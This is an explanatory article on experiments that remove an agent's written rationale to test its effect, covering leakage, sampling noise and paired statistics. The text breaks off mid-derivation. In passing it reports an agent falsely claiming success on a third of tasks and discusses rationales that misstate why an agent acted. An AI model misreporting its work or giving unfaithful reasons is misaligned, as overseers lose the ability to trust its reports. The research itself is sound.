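# Rationale-augmented agents: measuring how a stated reasoning step changes decisions in language-model agents

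## Agents that write a rationale before acting

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model act on something outside itself, such as a file system, a web shop or a code repository. The model receives a text and continues it with an action. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes the next action. In many agents, the model also writes out reasons for each action before taking it. This text is called the agent's rationale, and an agent that writes one is rationale-augmented.

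*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the name "chain of thought" to a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that leads to a model's final output. It used "rationale-augmented" to describe training methods. *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) then applied that term to prompts whose worked examples include a rationale between the input and the output.

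Researchers study whether writing a rationale changes what an agent does, by how much, and through what mechanism. An agent that writes sensible reasons and then acts sensibly might have taken the same action without writing anything. To check, researchers run an ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see what changes. The same agent does the same tasks once with a rationale step and once without it. Much of this work is very recent, and a good deal of it is in 2026 preprints, papers posted before peer review.

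### The loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to move the finished reports in a folder to an archive and to leave locked files alone. At first the model sees only this request. It writes that it needs to know what the folder contains, then gives the command to list the files. The program runs the command and appends the list, which shows two reports and a draft. The model writes that the first report looks finished but might be locked, and gives a command to check. The output shows that the file is locked, so the model writes that it will skip it and moves on to the second report. A complete run, from the request to the last command, is called a rollout. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a very similar agent for their experiments in *Computation, Not Memory*.

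The loop also runs without the rationales. The model sees the list of files and immediately gives a command, either a check or a move. Comparing runs with and without rationales can measure, for example, whether the model still checks for a lock before moving a file.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, write the two versions down compactly. Let $q$ be the request, and let $r_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ be the rationale, the action and the observation at step $t$. The context before step $t$ is everything so far:

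$$x_t = (q, r_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

With a rationale, the agent makes two draws from the model $\pi$:

$$r_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t, r_t)$$

Without one, it makes a single draw:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t)$$

The tilde means "drawn at random from" and the bar means "given". For a single decision, we can drop the subscripts and write $x$ for the context, $r$ for the rationale and $a$ for the action.

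The model may write many different rationales in the same context, so the chance of an action in the first version is an average over all of them:

$$P_{\text{with}}(a \mid x) = \sum_r \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, r)$$

This average need not equal $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability that the model takes the same action when it must act at once. In a hypothetical example, a model moves a locked file 20% of the time when it acts directly. When it writes a rationale first, it mentions the lock in 90% of its rationales and never moves the file after those. In the other 10%, it doesn't mention the lock, and it then moves the file half the time. The average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The rationale step has cut the error rate from 20% to 5%, and all the remaining errors follow rationales that omit the lock.

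The formula above keeps earlier rationales in the context $x_t$, which is called retention, but not every system does this. The standard chat format of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, deletes earlier reasoning before each new turn, as Mouseli and Moayedi point out. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models before GPT-5.6 also delete earlier reasoning by default, while the GPT-5.6 family keeps it by default. Two agents that both reason before every action can therefore have rather different contexts by the tenth step.

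### Sampling, and why two runs differ

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each candidate token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$. The program converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. With two candidates that score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at $T = 1$ and 88% at $T = 0.5$. This probability approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero, so "temperature 0" by convention means always taking the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. At any higher temperature, the choice is partly random. Each chosen token joins the context for the next, so one different choice can change the rest of the rationale, and then the action, the observation and everything after that.

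In the preprint *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests. Pairs of runs by the same agent on the same issue first differed within the first 1% of the text. For one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0.

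Outputs can differ between runs even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which varies with other users' traffic. The company's researchers gave a large Qwen3 model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers fixed the order of addition regardless of load, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

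In an agent, a slip this small can decide the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on an issue in Django, a web framework. The rationales match for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run turns to searching for a particular class and the other to checking the source code. The first run then searches a single file, puts its patch in the wrong place and fails. The second searches a whole directory and succeeds. The wording of the rationale may have caused the difference, but the same rounding noise could also have affected every later token, and one pair of runs is not enough to separate the two effects.

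*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) identifies sources of variation besides the model, including ambiguous task wording, tool errors, timeouts and delays in outside services. Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a preprint on agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. If an experimenter had added a rationale step to only the better Qwen run, the difference would have looked like a large effect of reasoning.

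### Where rationales come from

The oldest way to get a rationale from a language model is to prompt for one. Wei and colleagues placed eight worked examples, each with its reasoning, before a maths problem, and large models then wrote out their own reasoning. Prompting does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. ReAct, a prompt format that interleaves written thoughts with actions, applied the same idea to agents.

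Developers can also train a model to write rationales. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a preprint, describes a model that learned to reason before choosing between candidate actions. On 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores, it picked the right action 86.50% of the time when it reasoned first and 80.75% when it had to choose directly. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to decide at each turn whether to write a rationale.

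Most current commercial models have a thinking mode, a built-in setting in which the model writes a separate block of reasoning before its reply. This too is a product of training. Experimenters can turn it off on some models but not others. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 accept a request to turn thinking off, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 return an error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 models also reject a reasoning effort of "none". For several of the strongest models of late 2026, nobody outside the company can run the simplest comparison, which is to test the same model with thinking on and off.

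Thinking modes also restrict researchers in other ways. Anthropic returns either a summary of the reasoning written by a different model or nothing, never the raw text. OpenAI also hides the reasoning tokens. According to *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to running Claude on AWS, users cannot change the temperature while thinking is on, so researchers cannot use greedy decoding there for the runs that include a rationale.

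An agent can also give reasons in both its thinking block and its visible reply. Mouseli and Moayedi ran two Qwen models with thinking on and found that the visible replies contained a short note of reasoning in 72% of turns for one model and 83% for the other. Removing only the thinking block may therefore leave a rationale in place.

### What depends on the answer

Anthropic and OpenAI both bill hidden reasoning as output, so rationales cost money. OpenAI says a single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and an agent may incur this charge at every step. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday applications, Cheng and colleagues counted an average of 17,142 reasoning tokens per run for GLM-5.3 and 1,002 for GPT-5.5 at medium effort. GPT-5.5 completed more of the tasks (91.11% against 77.61%). Because these are different models, the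 results do not show that the extra reasoning was useless to GLM-5.3. Testing that requires a comparison within one agent.

Their own training method comes closer to doing that. It cut reasoning tokens by 32.3% to 80.2%, depending on the benchmark, compared with a conventionally trained version of the same 9-billion-parameter model, and success stayed about the same. The model trained this way could evidently do without a lot of the text, but this doesn't show whether the conventionally trained model relied on it.

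Early results on performance were mixed. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wang and colleagues found that hand-written rationales in the prompt made a large model clearly worse at some language tasks, including judging the sentiment of a sentence. These tasks were all single questions. A rationale can help or hurt an agent more, because a mistake at one step changes what the agent faces at the next.

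People also read rationales as explanations. If the tidying agent writes that it skipped a report because the file was locked, its user will naturally assume the lock was the cause. Proposals to supervise agents by monitoring their reasoning depend on the same assumption. It needs checking because a plausible rationale can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not give the considerations that produced the action. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into a model's behaviour, but added that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

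### Three things a rationale might be doing

Mouseli and Moayedi distinguish three roles that a rationale can play. It may carry out computation that the next action needs, leave notes for later decisions, or describe a decision without causing it.

Most people think of the rationale's role as computation. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform before producing an action. Writing text first extends that limit, because later tokens can build on earlier ones. For example, a report might start out unlocked, followed by three log entries that each say the lock was switched but don't give the new state. A rationale that reads "locked, unlocked, locked" works out the state one switch at a time. If the rationale plays this role, removing $r_t$ should change $a_t$.

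This leaves open whether a rationale helps because of its content or only because it adds tokens. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two controls. In one, the model wrote only dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation that solved the problem. In the other, it gave its answer before the reasoning. Both controls did about as well as no reasoning. This is evidence against extra tokens being the whole explanation, but the dots were a weak test because they took up much less space than the reasoning they replaced.

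If the rationale serves as notes, its effect comes later. The sentence "the first report is locked, skip it" may not change the current action but may still keep the model from checking the report again five steps later. In the notation, $r_t$ affects $a_{t+5}$ through the context $x_{t+5}$, which is possible only if the rationale is retained. Cheng and colleagues looked for such effects in successful runs of a Qwen model. They kept all reasoning up to some step, deleted the reasoning after it, left the actions and observations in place, and had the model generate the later actions again. The model often produced the original action, sometimes several steps past the cut. They take this to mean that early reasoning continues to support later actions. It may well do so, but some of those actions could have been obvious from the remaining commands and results, without any rationale.

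The remaining possibility is that the context alone determines the action and the rationale is only commentary. The model would then take the same action after any rationale it was likely to write, or after none, and deleting the rationale would not change this action or later ones. The commentary can still be accurate. The tidying agent may write that it is skipping a locked file, and the lock may be why it skips the file, even though writing the sentence did not affect what it did.

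A rationale can play different roles within one rollout, and even within one sentence. Listing the folder is the obvious first move whether or not the model writes anything beforehand, but the model may be unable to work out the state of a lock after three switches without writing. A success rate over whole rollouts combines both kinds of step, so the average effect can be small even if the rationale made no difference at nine steps and was necessary at the tenth.

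## Ways to remove the rationale, and what else each one changes

To compare an agent with and without its rationale, an experimenter has to stop the model from writing one. Every way of doing this also changes something else, such as the prompt, the weights or the number of tokens left for the action, and that change can itself raise or lower success.

| Manipulation | What stays the same | What changes besides the rationale |
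|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent not to explain | Weights, token budget, action format | The instructions; the agent may explain anyway |
| Examples that contain actions only | Weights, token budget, task instructions | Prompt length; any hints about the task in the deleted text |
| Starting the reply with the action tag | Weights, prompt, action format | The model must act from a position it may rarely have met in training |
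| Switching off the thinking mode | Weights, task instructions | Template text before the reply; room in a shared token budget; on some services, the temperature; often the visible reply |
| Lowering reasoning effort | Prompt, output format | Some reasoning remains; messages and notes may shrink too |
| Asking for the rationale after the action | Weights, token budget, roughly the amount of text | The instructions and the order of the fields; later steps may still see the rationale |
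| Comparing an "instruct" model with a "thinking" model | Prompt, tools, token budget | The weights, and so every learned habit |
| Training without rationales | Starting model, recorded actions | The final weights, the amount of training text and often the prompt at test time |

### Instructions, examples and the first words of the reply

The simplest method is to add a line to the prompt such as "give only the next command", but the model may ignore it. An instruction can also give the model information, which is easiest to see when experimenters add a rationale step. In the preprint *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), researchers told Qwen3 and Llama models to reason first about whether they could solve a task directly or needed a tool, then act on that assessment. They tried this under five rules about tool use, from "mandatory" to forbidden, so their result does not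 depend on one wording. But the added instruction also points out the choice between answering directly and calling a tool. A tighter control would raise that choice in both conditions and ask for a written answer in only one.

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), also a preprint, added the rationale as a "think" tool that only appends the model's text to its own context. Forcing a call to this tool before every step in simulated retail, airline and phone-service tasks did not consistently improve performance. The agent with the rationale also kept all its earlier thoughts in its context, so the comparison measures the combined effect of writing reasons and retaining them. An experimenter can test retention separately by deleting old rationales from the prompt while the agent keeps writing new ones.

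If the prompt contains worked examples, the experimenter can delete the rationale from each one and leave the actions. The model then tends to copy the shorter pattern. But deleting the rationales can also remove useful information. If one of them said that soap is usually near a sink, the agent may get worse at finding soap without it, even if the agent's own reasoning never helped.

A stricter method is prefilling, which means writing the first characters of the model's reply for it. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) began the reply with the tag that opens the action field, which left no place for a rationale before the action. The weights and the history are the same with and without the prefill. However, a model that always reasoned before acting in training has had little training in producing an action without a rationale, and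 this could cause some of any drop in success.

Asking for the rationale after the action, as Wei and colleagues did with maths problems in 2022, keeps the amount and style of text about the same. Text written after an answer cannot affect that answer, but if the program retains the text, an agent can still use it as a note at the next step. Moving the rationale therefore tests whether the rationale $r_t$ affects the action $a_t$, but leaves its effect on the next action, $a_{t+1}$, in place.

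### Switching thinking off, or only down

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, explain how the thinking switch works in Qwen3. Both modes use the same weights. With thinking on, the model writes a reasoning block, closes it and then answers. With thinking off, the chat template (the fixed text that the program wraps around each message) inserts an empty, closed block, and the model continues from there. The switch is therefore also a kind of prefill. It skips the usual place for reasoning, but the model can still reason in the visible reply.

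Some models let users reduce reasoning but not switch it off. In a June 2026 preprint, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues put teams of three agents in a survival game in which they gather materials, craft tools and fight. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same turn. Each agent can message its teammates and keep a private scratchpad. On the hardest setting, the researchers switched off reasoning in Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's interface did not allow this, so they used its lowest reasoning level, at which it still wrote about 198 reasoning tokens per step, enough for several sentences about every move.

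| Model | Reasoning | Coordination score | Base score | Scratchpad length (characters) | Scratchpad entries with planning words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 17.5% | 13.8% | 207 | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 9.7% | 10.3% | 69 | 35.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | On | 8.8% | 7.3% | 153 | 36.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Off | 5.5% | 4.6% | 228 | 73.9% |

The scores are percentages of the maximum reward, for cooperative achievements and for the rest of the game. Both models scored lower on both measures. Gemini lost more points even though it kept some of its reasoning, but this does not mean that it depends on reasoning more than Gemma does, because the cuts were different. Gemini's loss of 7.8 points in coordination is a minimum for the loss under full removal only if the remaining 198 tokens were helping.

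Even the figure of 198 may be too low. In their analysis of the high-reasoning runs, Tessera and colleagues mention that Gemini's interface returned a summary of the model's reasoning. If their token count at the low setting also comes from such summaries, the hidden reasoning could have been longer.

### Leakage

The last two columns of the table show that Gemini's notes shrank along with its reasoning, while Gemma's notes grew. Words such as "will", "next" and "then" appeared in twice as many of Gemma's notes. In one, Gemma works out a route to a tree square by square and keeps correcting the direction the agent should face. In another, it reviews several failed moves west and concludes that a building site blocks the way. Leakage means that reasons appear elsewhere in the output after an experimenter has closed off their usual place.

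The prompt asks for the action first and the scratchpad last, so an agent that follows the format writes the leaked text too late to affect its current move. However, the program includes recent scratchpad notes in each turn's new prompt. Switching off Gemma's reasoning therefore removed computation before the action and may have added notes that the agent could read on later turns. Gemma's scores still fell, so any added notes did not make up for the loss.

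Most measurements of leakage come from maths and science questions rather than agents. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, an American competition for school students. With thinking on, the model solved 63% of them and wrote 11,395 tokens on average; with thinking off, it solved 24% and still wrote 4,062 tokens. On three benchmarks, another language model acting as judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies from Qwen3 models with thinking off. The example problem in the paper includes the instruction to "reason step by step", so in such cases the model was following instructions. The same thing can happen in agents. The default prompt in the survival game also tells agents to think before acting, so an experimenter who switches off the thinking block has to remove such lines too.

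*Path-Lock Expert* (2026), a preprint, likewise describes the no-thinking setting of released models as a softened form of thinking. One way to get a model to answer directly is to train it only on direct answers. Wang and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained a second copy on a mixture of thinking and direct answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the first copy scored 53% with 430 tokens per answer and never used words such as "wait" or "hmm". The second, with thinking off, scored 77% with 2,971 tokens per answer and used such words 64,622 times across the evaluation. Reasoning that leaked into the second copy's answers probably accounts for a good part of the 24-point gap between these two "no thinking" conditions, although the copies also learned from different data.

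Leakage usually makes a rationale look less useful than it is. Let $S_1$ be the success rate with rationales and $S_0$ the rate with none at all, and suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the "without" runs contain leaked reasons that work as well as the originals. If leaks are no more common on easy tasks than on hard ones, the measured difference is

$$S_1 - \left[\lambda S_1 + (1-\lambda) S_0\right] = (1-\lambda)(S_1 - S_0)$$

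With $\lambda = 0.75$, a true effect of 20 points would be measured as 5. Leaked reasons are often shorter than the originals and may work less well, in which case the measured effect would shrink less. But when leakage is heavy, a null result is very weak evidence that the rationale has no effect.

Further training can make leakage worse. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths by reinforcement learning with thinking off. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its replies grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, with ten times as many words of reflection. In another preprint, *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) altered the internal activations of similarly trained models to undo their shift towards the thinking mode. They estimate that 42% to 79% of the accuracy gain depended on that shift. An agent whose developers fine-tuned it with thinking off may therefore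 be a poor stand-in for an agent without rationales.

The crudest way to check for leakage is to count tokens in the visible reply. Another is to count words that signal reflection, but this suits maths better than agents, because a complete rationale such as "the file is locked, so skip it" can contain none of these words. A judge model or a human reader can also classify each reply, which works for any agent as long as someone checks a sample of the judge model's verdicts.

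With open weights, researchers can also use the model's own probabilities. Zhu and colleagues score a reply $y$ by

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{n}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid p_T)}{\pi_0(y \mid p_N)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $p_T$ is the question followed by an open thinking block, $p_N$ is the same question followed by an empty closed one, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply. A positive score means the text is more probable as thinking than as a direct reply. With thinking off for both models, a reply from the trained 8-billion-parameter model outscored one from the original model in 94% of comparisons, against the 50% expected if training had changed nothing. The score measures resemblance to thinking text, so style can raise it as well as substance.

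### Different models and different training

Some developers release separate "instruct" and "thinking" versions of a model, so experimenters can swap the model while holding the prompt, tools and token limit fixed. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a preprint on agents that operate a desktop computer, did this on 309 tasks. Adding software tools to the usual screenshots raised the thinking model's success rate and lowered the instruct model's. The instruct model invented tool names 97 times, all within two tasks, while the thinking model never did. The instruct model also ended 33.0% of tasks with a false success, compared with 21.7% for the thinking model, and its outputs were six to seven times shorter. Any of these differences could come from the missing rationale or from training that taught one model more about tools, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

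Training two copies of the same starting model, one with rationales and one without, gives more control. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a shopper's next action on Amazon's website, using 31,865 recorded sessions. The recordings included no reasons for the shoppers' actions, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one for each action. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B learned to write a reason and then an action, while the other saw no reasons in training or testing.

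The researchers mainly measured how often a model predicted the shopper's exact next action. As an additional test, they checked whether it could tell if a session would end in a purchase, and scored this with F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of $P$, the share of predicted purchases that really happened, and $R$, the share of real purchases that the model predicted. On a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 of 33.86 with the reasons and 26.92 without them. Its accuracy on individual actions was nearly the same with the reasons (17.26%) as without them (16.67%). Adding the reasons raised a small Llama model's F1 from 4.73 to 33.99, but much of that gain reflects how badly the model did without them.

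The two copies of Qwen differed in more than whether they reasoned before acting, so the 7-point difference between them doesn't isolate the benefit of that reasoning. Claude wrote each reason after seeing what the shopper did, and at test time the prompt included its reasons for all the shopper's earlier actions. The copy with reasons therefore had a stronger model's interpretation of the session so far, while the other had only the pages and clicks. The copy with reasons had also trained on more text.

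There is a more general problem, which the following notation makes clear. Let $S_{ij}$ be the score of a model, where $i$ is 1 if it trained with rationales and $j$ is 1 if it writes them when tested. Then

$$S_{11} - S_{00} = (S_{11} - S_{10}) + (S_{10} - S_{00})$$

The first bracket is the effect of writing a rationale at run time, and the second is the effect of having trained on rationales. The shopper study reports their sum, 6.94 points. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed $S_{10}$, the score of the model trained with rationales but acting without them. Lu and colleagues say that their format, which put the rationale and the action in separate turns, made this test difficult.

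Liu and colleagues could run that test because they used prefilling. They trained Qwen3 models on successful agent runs with rationales and tested checkpoints with and without a rationale. Rationales helped throughout, but actions improved at about the same pace in both conditions. So a model that trains on rationales can get better at acting without them, and the second bracket in the shopper study could be large.

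Liu and colleagues suspect that this improvement came from imitating the good action in every training example, rather than from the rationales. When they removed the training signal on the action from 30% of the examples, the advantage of writing a rationale generally grew in two of their three environments. They have no copy trained on actions alone, which would supply $S_{00}$.

Removing the rationale at run time and removing it in training also inform different decisions. Someone deciding whether an existing agent should keep writing reasons needs $S_{11} - S_{10}$. A developer deciding whether to collect rationales for training needs the other terms too. *ToolSearcher* (2026), a preprint on choosing tools from a large collection, includes both kinds of test. One uses a version of its own model that plans before each search, in training and in use. The other runs three general-purpose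 models with thinking on and off. Thinking did not improve the general-purpose models' overall results, but this is weak evidence about the purpose-trained model, which could have learned what to reason about.

### What to report for each condition

The manipulations fail in different ways, so readers need a few counts from both conditions to interpret the success rates. The most basic is the number of tokens, which should be reported separately for the thinking block, the visible text before the action, and the text after it, including notes and messages. For Gemini in the survival game, the label "reasoning reduced" alone would have left out about 198 tokens per step. Where a company hides the reasoning, the billed token count is often the best available measure.

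The report should also give the share of replies that still contain reasons after the rationale is removed. It should give the same share for the "with" condition, because an agent may skip its rationale on some steps. It should also state what counts as a reason and whether the reason came before the action.

A rationale can affect the format of a reply as well as the choice of action. In the survival game, the program prompts the agent again after an invalid reply, and if the retries also fail, the agent does nothing that turn. Tessera and colleagues report that the program could extract a valid action more than 98% of the time for eleven of their thirteen models, but only 61% to 64% of the time for a smaller Gemma model and 70% to 90% for one of the Qwen models. For either of those two, an apparently large effect of rationales on decisions could really be an effect on formatting. It helps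 to count invalid replies before any retries, since a retry lets the model change its action as well as its formatting.

Truncated replies should be counted separately. Each agent in that game has 8,192 tokens for its whole reply, including reasoning, and the prompt includes a warning that an agent that uses them all on reasoning will lose its turn. A limit like this mostly hurts the condition with rationales. If that condition does worse, the limit may be the cause, and a larger one might reverse the result.

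Discarding runs with invalid or truncated replies can still bias the comparison. Agents are likely to write longest on the hardest tasks, so the condition with the rationale would lose more of its hard tasks and look better than it is. It is safer to fix the format or raise the length limit, then rerun both conditions.

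## Paired runs and the statistics of the difference

After running an agent with and without a rationale, the experimenter needs to know whether chance could explain the difference in success rates. Some tasks are much harder than others, and that variation can hide the effect of a rationale. The experimenter can remove much of this variation by pairing each run that has a rationale with a run on the same task that has none, and then studying the differences within pairs.

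### What to pair

The simplest way to pair runs is by task, so that both begin with the same request. If the task has a random element, such as which files start out locked, the runs should also share a starting state. Mouseli and Moayedi gave each rollout, which they call an episode, a number that fixed its starting state, and used the same numbers in every condition so that none could get easier folders by luck.

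In a fixed-history comparison, the experimenter takes a finished run, keeps everything in the context up to some action, and has the model make that decision once with a rationale and once without. Because the history is identical, the two decisions are more closely matched than two rollouts with the same task and starting state, which can diverge after the first action.

### Whole rollouts and single decisions

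The two designs measure different effects, which can differ greatly in size. Take a hypothetical task of ten steps in which any mistake causes failure. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time with a rationale and 97% of the time without one succeeds in $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ and $0.97^{10} \approx 74\%$ of its rollouts, respectively. A difference of 2 points per decision becomes about 17 points per rollout, and with thirty steps it would be about 34 points. A large effect on one decision may also leave the final success rate unchanged if the agent can recover from a mistake. For example, if moving a locked file only produces an error message, the agent can read the message and try something else.

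Rollouts also lead the two agents into different situations. In the file-system task, Qwen3-8B made 1.14 attempts per episode to move or delete a file from the log folder when it acted directly, and 1.47 when it reasoned first and kept only its past commands. An error rate per attempt therefore compares two different sets of attempts. Let $g_1(x)$ and $g_0(x)$ be the chances of a good action in context $x$ with and without a rationale, and let $d_1$ and $d_0$ be the distributions of contexts that the two agents reach in their own rollouts. The gap in the average quality of their actions is

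$$E_{d_1}[g_1] - E_{d_0}[g_0] = E_{d_1}[g_1 - g_0] + \left(E_{d_1}[g_0] - E_{d_0}[g_0]\right)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the rationale on decisions in the contexts the reasoning agent reaches. The bracketed term is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of contexts, measured by how well an agent without a rationale would do in each. A rollout comparison mixes the two terms. A fixed-history comparison that uses the reasoning agent's histories estimates only the first.

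A drawback of saved histories is that the agent without a rationale is given a history it might never have produced. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model from episodes in which the agent had reasoned, so the histories contain a reasoning agent's commands and any short notes in its visible replies. An agent that acts directly may do better because the earlier choices were careful, or worse because the history is unlike its own. Mouseli and Moayedi caution against directly comparing absolute error rates from saved histories with those from rollouts. One remedy is to save histories from both kinds of agent and report the effect on each set separately. If the two effects are close, the origin of the histories probably matters little.

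Someone deciding whether to switch reasoning off in a working agent needs to know the rollout effect, because users will experience both the errors that compound over a run and the agent's recoveries from them. Fixed histories are better for measuring how a rationale changes the next action.

### Why a shared seed does not align two runs

A seed is a number from which a program generates a fixed list of random numbers, and the sampler uses this list to choose tokens. Even if both runs in a pair have the same seed, they use different random numbers to choose their actions when only one run writes a rationale first. Suppose the sampler uses one number per token, the first number is 0.62 and the 41st is 0.17. An agent that acts at once uses 0.62 to choose the first token of its action, while an agent that first writes a 40-token rationale uses 0.17.

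The same random number can also pick different tokens in the two runs. If "move" covers the range from 0 to 0.5 and "check" covers the rest, a draw of 0.62 gives "check". If the text so far has raised the probability of "move" to 0.8, the same draw gives "move". Once the texts differ, sharing the list of random numbers no longer makes the two runs' sampling noise match. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. The paper's formulas treat two models' answers as independent once the question is fixed.

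A shared environment seed is still useful, since it can fix the starting state and any outside events. The environment should draw those events in advance, because if it draws them as the agent acts, an extra command in one run can shift every later event.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the noise between repeats but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and no number of repeats can reduce that variance.

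Lowering the temperature can change how many issues an agent solves, and it does not always reduce the variation between runs. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview in their own small agent program, it solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same program, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 percentage points at temperature 0.6 to 1.2 at temperature 0.

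### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 300 tasks once with a rationale and once without. The numbers are invented:

| | Succeeds without a rationale | Fails without a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with a rationale | 120 | 45 |
| Fails with a rationale | 25 | 110 |

The agent succeeds on 165 tasks with a rationale (55.0%) and on 145 without (48.3%). The 230 pairs with the same outcome in both conditions contribute nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the 70 discordant pairs. Let $b = 45$ be the number of tasks that succeed only with a rationale, $c = 25$ the number that succeed only without one, and $n = 300$. The difference and its paired standard error are

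$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 6.7 \text{ points}, \qquad SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 2.8 \text{ points}$$

The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here it runs from 1.3 to 12.1 points, so it excludes zero.

McNemar's test reaches the same conclusion by another route. If the rationale made no difference, a discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

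$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{400}{70} = 5.7$$

A value above 3.84 has a probability below 5% if there is no effect, and 5.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017. This approximation is poor when there are few discordant pairs, so it is better then to compute the coin-toss probability exactly. In this example, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 25 in 70 tosses is about 0.02. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a preprint on email agents, uses the exact test where each condition has a single run.

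Now suppose the experimenter throws away the pairing and compares the two success rates as if they came from separate sets of tasks. With $\hat p_1$ = 0.550 and $\hat p_0$ = 0.483,

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n}} = 4.1 \text{ points}$$

The interval now runs from −1.3 to 14.6 points and includes zero, although the data are the same. Pairing helps because tasks that are easy in one condition tend to be easy in the other. If the outcomes were unrelated, about 80 tasks would succeed in both conditions by coincidence, and here 120 do. The variance of a difference shows the benefit directly:

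$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free", since it needs no extra runs.

Some of the 45 tasks gained and 25 tasks lost with the rationale would change cells in the table if the agent tried again, so the test does not show that the rationale caused every gain and loss. Counts of tasks gained and lost, like those for shopping agents with and without thinking, need to be compared with the changes between repeats of one condition.

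### What repeat runs add

Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the chances that the agent succeeds on a given task with and without a rationale. If it makes one run in each condition, the outcomes disagree when one run succeeds and the other fails:

$$D_{\text{between}} = p_1(1-p_0) + p_0(1-p_1) = p_1 + p_0 - 2p_1p_0$$

Two runs in the same condition disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, because either of them can be the one that succeeds. The average of this over the two conditions is

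$$D_{\text{within}} = p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0) = p_1 + p_0 - p_1^2 - p_0^2$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the single terms and leaves a square:

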